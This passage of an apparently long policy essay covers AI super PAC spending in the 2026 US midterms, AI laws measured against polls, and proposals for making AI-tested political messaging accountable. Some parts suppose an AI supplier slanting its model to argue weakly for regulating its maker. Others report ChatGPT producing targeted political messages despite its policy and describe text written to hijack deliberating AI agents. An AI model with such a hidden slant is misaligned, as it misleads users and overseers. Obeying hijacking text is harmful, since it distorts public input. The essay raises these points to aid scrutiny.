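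Both networks used separate committees to run ads for Democrats and Republicans. One committee that Leading the Future funded praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA," while another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior." Public First's committees did much the same in Texas. Koltai notes that none of these ads mentioned AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that most ads from AI super PACs in the Texas primaries did not explicitly mention AI.

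Exceptions included an ad that Alliance for a Better Future bought in Kansas, which promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit," according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The group's candidate lost.

An ad that leaves out AI may be a form of priming. It isn't quite crafted talk, because it doesn't try to win support for an AI policy. If voters choose a candidate for loyalty or opposition to President Trump, donors can gain an ally on AI without changing anyone's opinion of AI. A spokesman for Leading the Future told Axios that the group was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions" (*Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026).

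The groups could have chosen such ads without testing messages, because public polls already showed that praising AI was risky. Outsiders would also struggle to find out whether the groups tested their ads. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), an ethics group alleges that Leading the Future's two main committees concealed the firms that made their ads by sending more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware corporations.

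### How the races ended

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The table shows some of the races that drew the most attention, with figures from Sataua and White.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
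| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's Republican committee and a pro-data-center group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
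| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, but Stan notes that Micah Lasher, who defeated him, also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore didn't replace a supporter of regulation with an opponent, though it may have succeeded in frightening other legislators.

In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. For the data center issue to have decided the race, it would have had to switch about one voter in 45 from Graham to Andrews. That seems possible, but most Republicans backed by either network in close races lost, which suggests that a good year for Democrats explains much of the result.

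Overall win rates are even less informative. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network claimed a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The AI groups also avoided close contests in the fall. According to Sledge, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

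### What the government did

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and the budget became law without it. The margin overstates how many senators opposed the idea. For example, Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Later that year, House Republican leaders tried to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill, then gave up.

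In December 2025, President Trump acted without Congress. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws they considered too burdensome. Only courts or Congress can strike down or override those laws.

In June 2026, Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and OpenAI limited a release at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is licensing in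 practice.

Two proposals from the fall of 2026 have not become law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw AI systems far more capable than people, as well as systems with "precursor" traits listed in the bill. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, is much narrower. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

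Some narrower laws have passed. In May 2025, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. California and New York have enacted laws requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

### Whether policy matches opinion

Congruence varies a good deal from measure to measure.

| Measure | Closest poll result | Outcome | Match with the majority? |
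|---|---|---|---|
| Ban by Congress on state AI laws | 16% would bar states from regulating AI | Senate removed the ban | Yes |
| Presidential order against state laws | 70% would leave states some authority, but 52% want federal leadership | Trump signed it | Mostly no |
| Required disclosure of safety tests | 89% support it | No federal requirement | No |
| Independent review before release | 89% support it | Voluntary access for the government | Partly |
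| Federal power to block risky systems | 80% support it | No new law, but the administration has used export controls | Partly |
| Ban on superintelligence | Polls on safety rules don't settle it | Bill has not passed | Unclear |
| New local data centers | 61% oppose them | Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures | Yes |

Lawmaking matches public opinion most clearly on a measure that Congress declined to pass and on questions that voters decided themselves. It differs from public opinion most clearly on disclosure, where the public wants a new federal law that Congress has not passed.

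Anthropic's draft shows why "partly" is sometimes the best available answer. It would give the government a "power to block," which, like "a rent cap," can be strong or weak. The poll doesn't show whether people would want officials to have to prove an imminent catastrophe in court.

The public may not prefer the stronger version. Two-thirds of Americans doubt that the government will regulate AI effectively, and most worry about officials using AI rules to punish critics. Some might welcome a judge's involvement, but others would distrust the draft because of its source. Verasight found that 43% think companies write regulations mainly to benefit themselves, while 9% think such proposals mainly protect the public.

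### Why policy might not follow

Gridlock could explain the missing federal law by itself. In Gilens and Page's data, even proposals that four fifths of affluent people supported had only about a 45% chance of adoption within four years. If a government that ignored the public adopted 20% of popular proposals, a popular proposal would fail 80% of the time under that government and 55% of the time under one with the 45% rate. One failure would therefore be only about 1.5 times as likely under the government that ignored the public. Most of the AI proposals are also less than two years old, while the 45% figure covers four years.

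Low salience is consistent with the contrast between data centers and safety testing. A legislator who blocks a disclosure rule may lose few votes even if 89% of people support it, because few voters will notice. Axios reported in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

Opinion may also be partly unformed. When Annenberg questioned the same people about four months apart, their answers about local data centers correlated at 0.55. If random noise caused all the instability, only about 55% of the variation in answers would reflect lasting differences between people. The true share is probably higher, because some people really did change their minds. Annenberg gives no such figure for its question on regulation. Views of AI in general have also shifted quickly. In Napolitan News Service surveys, voters who called AI programs good for America outnumbered those who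 called them bad by 20 points in July 2025, but the two groups were equal by March 2026. An official might reasonably hesitate to base a detailed law on such opinions, though support for some kind of regulation has been steady.

Officials also have an honest reason to differ from the majority because experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is and whether a delay would reduce the danger or give China the lead. A senator who votes against a popular rule may sincerely believe that voters would oppose it if they knew more. This is a weaker defense for opposing a disclosure rule, since published test results would help settle the experts' disagreement.

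Lobbying is also plausible. CNBC (2026) reported that AI companies and executives hoped their election spending would influence bills in Congress, and Leading the Future wants the same single national standard that Trump has sought. But a shared aim doesn't show that the money caused the policy. The Senate rejected the ban on state laws before Leading the Future existed, and Trump's advisers had their own reasons for wanting a national standard. The two networks also pushed in opposite directions, which could produce a stalemate even if both had influence.

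Crafted talk is possible too, but no public evidence links any of these votes, orders or bills to message testing. The argument that regulation would let China win does not look like a message chosen through testing. According to Change Research, Trump, Cruz and the former White House adviser David Sacks have all used it, although most voters still choose rules when a pollster asks about the trade-off. The three men may simply believe the argument, or they may be speaking to donors and colleagues. The argument could also work better in a speech than in a survey question, but only an experiment could show that.

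*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in November. From January 2027, researchers can more easily compare the party's ads with the bills it passes. Democrats, who ran against Big Tech, could keep the promise in many of their ads by charging data centers more for electricity, but still leave safety testing voluntary and not pass the disclosure rule that 89% of the public supports.

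## Rules that could make tested messaging accountable

A senator who opposes a bill requiring AI companies to publish their safety tests might use ChatGPT to draft a speech explaining why. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, would then be helping to argue against a law that would bind it. A senator who supports the bill might also use ChatGPT.

### When the supplier is the company to be regulated

A supplier could abuse this position. It could train its model to argue slightly better against regulating AI than for it, read customers' drafts to learn which lawmakers are wavering, or enforce its campaign rules more strictly against critics than allies. Even without deliberate abuse, an office that uses a tool every day may hesitate to back a law that the tool's maker opposes.

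No public evidence shows that a company has done any of this, but there is some evidence of dependence. *Congress spends 88% of its AI budget on ChatGPT* (Stan, 2026) reports from House records that ChatGPT accounts for about 88% of visible AI spending in Congress. But Democrats spent the most and have also been the loudest skeptics of AI, so using the tool doesn't seem to have ended their skepticism.

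OpenAI also tries to influence AI policy openly. *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections* (Jones, 2026) reports that its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, published proposals for midterm candidates in January 2026 that included free access to basic AI tools. OpenAI says in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it has given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, although its president helped fund Leading the Future.

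The bills a company supports may also reflect its interests. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI backs a Senate bill against knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, observes that neither this bill nor another OpenAI supports appears to burden the companies whose models produce such content. The bill may still be a good one, since the person who spreads a fake usually deserves most of the blame.

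Existing tests of political bias could miss a model's slant in favor of its maker. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that two Claude models scored 95% and 96% on a test of how evenly they treat views from across the political spectrum. A model could do well on that test and still argue weakly for AI laws its maker dislikes, because opinion on AI doesn't divide neatly into left and right.

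Researchers could look for such a slant directly by having a company's model and an open model run by a university each write arguments for and against the same disclosure bill, then measuring the persuasive effects on real people. Suppose the company's model raises support by 3 points when arguing for the bill and lowers it by 5 when arguing against, while the open model moves support by 4 points either way. The company's model then leans 2 points further against the bill than the open model. If answers vary by 20 points, as in the earlier examples, reliably detecting that lean would take about 3,100 respondents for each of the four sets of arguments, which would cost about $31,000 at $2.50 a respondent.

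### Whether the EU's AI Act covers message testing

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. Companies may still sell such systems, but they must assess the risks and meet standards for accuracy and human oversight. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the start date for these duties has moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

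The Act exempts systems whose output doesn't reach people directly, such as software for organizing a campaign's administration or logistics, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Message testing fits the general wording better than it fits the examples. If a model ranks a hundred drafts, only the campaign's staff see the ranking. But voters do see the winning draft, and choosing the most persuasive argument is very different from organizing logistics.

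The examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) suggest that most message testing would not be classified as high-risk, though the guidelines don't mention it. The line they draw is close to the one in OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, which apply to the company's customers.

| Use of AI | European Commission draft | OpenAI rules |
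|---|---|---|
| Drafting slogans for people to deliver | Not high-risk | Allowed |
| Summarizing polls | Not high-risk if the only purpose is to inform | Allowed for internal use |
| Ranking drafts on synthetic respondents | Not mentioned, probably not high-risk | Not mentioned, probably allowed |
| Deciding which voters get which ad | High-risk | Prohibited |
| Running a chatbot that argues for a candidate | High-risk | Prohibited |

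The Commission would judge linked tools as one system, to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting up a product. A platform that wrote ads, tested them on synthetic respondents and sent each one to the voters it was most likely to persuade would probably be high-risk as a whole. A campaign might avoid that classification by buying the testing and the ad delivery from separate companies.

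European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* recommends closing part of this gap by classifying voter-data analysis according to whether the results feed directly into efforts to influence voters. That seems better than classifying it by who sees the output, though a campaign could still claim it commissioned the analysis only for information. The Commission plans to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026.

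The high-risk category is also limited to elections and referendums. A governor who tests explanations for a veto two years before an election could say the aim was to explain a decision. Unbias the News' *Is AI becoming democracy’s little helper?* criticizes the Act for a related gap: it has no clear provision for lawmakers who use AI to draft or amend laws.

Classifying message testing as high-risk might make the tools more accurate without making officials more honest. A more accurate tool would make it easier for officials to find the description that best hides a bill's weaknesses.

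### What ad laws and company policies miss

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which took effect in October 2025, is broader because it covers ads meant to influence legislation as well as elections, so it would apply to paid ads about a rent cap. Viewers must be able to learn who paid, how much, and whether the sponsor used AI to target or deliver the ad. Sponsors don't have to disclose whether AI wrote the ad or how many other drafts it outperformed in testing. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU rather than comply, and campaigns' ordinary posts don't carry these disclosures.

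American laws mostly deal with fakes. More than 30 states limit political deepfakes, but many have little money for enforcement and some of the laws face constitutional challenges, according to a Washington Post analysis excerpted on Slashdot. A federal judge struck down one of California's laws in 2025 on free-speech grounds. Google goes further with its own advertisers and bans AI impersonations of public figures even when the ad discloses them, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Ads Disallows Impersonate Public Figures With AI*. These rules don't cover a governor who personally calls the weak bill "a cap on rent increases."

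AI companies' policies apply earlier, while a campaign is still writing its messages. OpenAI bans creating campaign messages "at scale," which includes emails, texts and personalized ads, even if a person reviews each one. The Post found in September 2026 that 39 congressional candidates had reported paying for OpenAI subscriptions. OpenAI allows internal work such as planning and analyzing polls, so a subscription alone doesn't show a violation, but two of the candidates said in their filings that they had used theirs for advertising.

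OpenAI has had trouble enforcing its limits on political messaging for years. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* describes a Post investigation in which ChatGPT readily wrote messages aimed at suburban women in their 40s and city dwellers in their 20s. In 2026, the Post found that enforcement still varied, even within a single day. *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026) reports that OpenAI set up a "war room" before the midterms to watch for misuse.

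Companies can also change their policies at any time. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with narrower bans on deception and on targeting voters. Anthropic now allows requests for campaign content, so a campaign that ChatGPT turns away can ask Claude for the same email. Bernard found no clear election policy at xAI. A campaign that runs an open model on its own computers needs no company's permission.

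### Disclosing what was tested

A disclosure law could show whether the governor tested different rent policies or only different descriptions of one, which none of these rules would reveal. It could make candidates and officeholders file a log of each test with its date, the versions compared, the results, and whether the respondents were real or simulated. A log with 40 descriptions of the weak bill and no question about a 3% cap would show that the governor had tested only wording. The dates would help show whether the governor had chosen a bill before the tests.

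Testing software already records most of this, so filing it would take little effort. The bigger drawback is that opponents would learn which arguments work. Publishing the log six months later would protect a campaign's plans and, in the governor's case, would still give voters a year and a half to consider what the log shows.

Campaigns would object that drafts reveal messages they considered and rejected. American courts have generally accepted laws that make campaigns disclose donors and spending, but they give internal strategy more protection. In 2010, a federal appeals court let the campaign behind California's ban on same-sex marriage withhold internal communications about its messages, because forced disclosure could discourage people from taking part in politics. A law that made campaigns disclose only the date and subject of each test, and whether the versions differed in policy,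 would have a better chance in court. Staff on a public payroll would have a weaker claim to secrecy than a private campaign.

Simulated tests would be easy to hide. A law that applied only above a spending threshold would miss them, because a staff member can rank drafts in a chat window for almost nothing. Campaigns could also leave testing to outside groups. Consultants told the Post they expected campaigns to do this with AI-generated ads. Campaigns could also add one token question about a policy they never meant to consider.

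### Publishing research that taxpayers fund

A government could routinely publish the opinion research it buys, instead of waiting for a lawsuit as Germany's did. Readers could then check whether officials knew what the public wanted when they acted. The free-speech objection is weak here, because the government would be releasing its own records. A stronger objection is that officials need to ask awkward questions privately, and may stop asking whether people understand a policy's drawbacks if opponents will read the answers. Delaying publication by a few months would ease that concern too.

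The simplest way to evade this rule is to have someone else pay. American presidents' parties have usually paid for White House polls, which the rule wouldn't cover. The rule would also have to count simulated respondents as opinion research. House records can show that an office bought ChatGPT, but not whether its staff asked it how tenants would react to a veto. Offices don't always volunteer such information. Unbias the News reports that Ramiro Rosario, a councilman in Porto Alegre, Brazil, secretly used ChatGPT to write a law about stolen water meters and revealed it only after the law had taken effect.

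### Archives of what different voters received

A public archive could hold every version of an ad, text or official letter that went to more than, say, 100 people, along with a description of who received it. If the governor sent renters a letter about legal aid and landlords a letter about the veto, the public could see both letters and which group received each. Near-identical versions would count as one, so that a campaign couldn't stay under the threshold by changing a few words in each letter.

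Storing 100,000 letters costs little, but reading them all would take a very long time. A sample would be enough for some purposes. If 2% of the letters misstated the governor's decision, a journalist who read 150 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Chatbot conversations are harder to publish because they contain voters' own words, so the archive might hold only the bot's instructions and a sample of its replies with personal details removed.

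The legal risk depends partly on who has to keep the archive. In 2019, a federal appeals court blocked Maryland from making news websites publish information about the political ads they carried, ruling that the state was forcing publishers to speak. Requiring official letters to be archived is less legally risky because taxpayers fund them. Campaigns could still evade the rule by giving volunteers different talking points for different neighborhoods. That takes more work than sending 100,000 letters, so the archive might at least make tailoring laborious again.

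### Setting statements beside votes

Publishing an official's statements next to their votes requires no new law. Watchdog groups could use AI to compare a governor's speech on rents with the text of the signed bill, including its exemptions. In a related study, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) built AI agents that represented individual Swiss lawmakers, each drawing on that lawmaker's legislative record. The agents deliberated within their parties, and the study compared the resulting positions with the parties' official communications to see which captured a wider range of members' views.

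Most of the work would be checking the results. Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements contradict the record, and the software catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the other 950. It would flag about 93 statements, just over half of them wrongly. A person would have to review every flagged statement before publication, though that is much less work than reading all 1,000.

A private group that published such comparisons would be exercising its freedom of speech, but a government office that rated politicians' honesty would be far more worrying, because whoever controlled it could use it against opponents. Politicians could respond to the comparisons by making vaguer statements, or by voting for strict bills they expect the other chamber to block. The comparisons should therefore include amendments and what eventually became law.

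The EU's draft guidelines would treat AI systems that match voters with parties more strictly than message testing. A system that told voters which party's positions were closest to their own would be high-risk, because it could steer their votes. A system that only monitors what elected officials propose would not be high-risk.

### Public input that officials don't control

The other proposals would show what officials did, but voters also need a way to say what they want without an official choosing the questions. Few parliaments seem to use AI for this. Unbias the News counted 72 examples of AI use that parliaments had reported to an international association by July 2025. Seven of them involved public engagement.

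*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether AI agents could speak for people in discussions of AI policy. An agent interviews a person, then represents them in a discussion with other agents while another AI drafts the policy. In an early version, simulated people were so easily satisfied by written policy statements that the discussions ended almost at once. The researchers switched to dividing a budget among four priorities, where more for one meant less for another. People who want different things can agree on vague wording such as "a rent cap", so budgets show more clearly what they want.

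The study then compared three procedures with 746 people. They discussed a budget directly with AI agents, sent an agent to speak for them, or gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Most preferred to take part directly. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. But the four other participants in the direct discussions were simulated, so the results show how people felt about the process rather than what a real public would decide.

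The researchers also ran 5,947 discussions among simulated people to see who got their way. They measured how close the final budget came to the one each person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

If a person wants to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on 25 for each priority, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80. People had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude also had more influence.

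An organized group could exploit this by giving its members effective instructions for their agents. Gudiño-Rosero studied a cruder attack, in which participants write text designed to hijack the AI into amplifying or suppressing certain opinions. Organizers could limit message length, rotate the speaking order and give everyone the same model. Participants might object to limits on how they argue, but town meetings also limit speaking time, and participation would be voluntary.

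The supplier again has a conflict of interest when the subject is AI policy. All eight researchers on the study were affiliated with Google DeepMind, whose parent company such policies would regulate. The budget format also lets whoever writes the four priorities leave out options they dislike. In the privacy example, people could divide money among consent, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data and personal ownership of data, but they couldn't ask for larger fines on companies. An independent body could reduce both problems by letting supporters and opponents of a bill add options, and by repeating the exercise with models from several companies.

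A smaller version would be enough for the rent cap. The independent body could ask 1,500 randomly chosen residents about the size of the cap and its exemptions. At $2.50 a respondent, this would cost about $3,750, though a properly representative sample would cost more. Officials might ignore the results, as most legislators ignored Kalla and Porter's dashboard, so a law could require the governor to publish a written reply to them before signing or vetoing a bill. The governor's staff could use AI to polish the reply, but the reply would appear beside the survey results.
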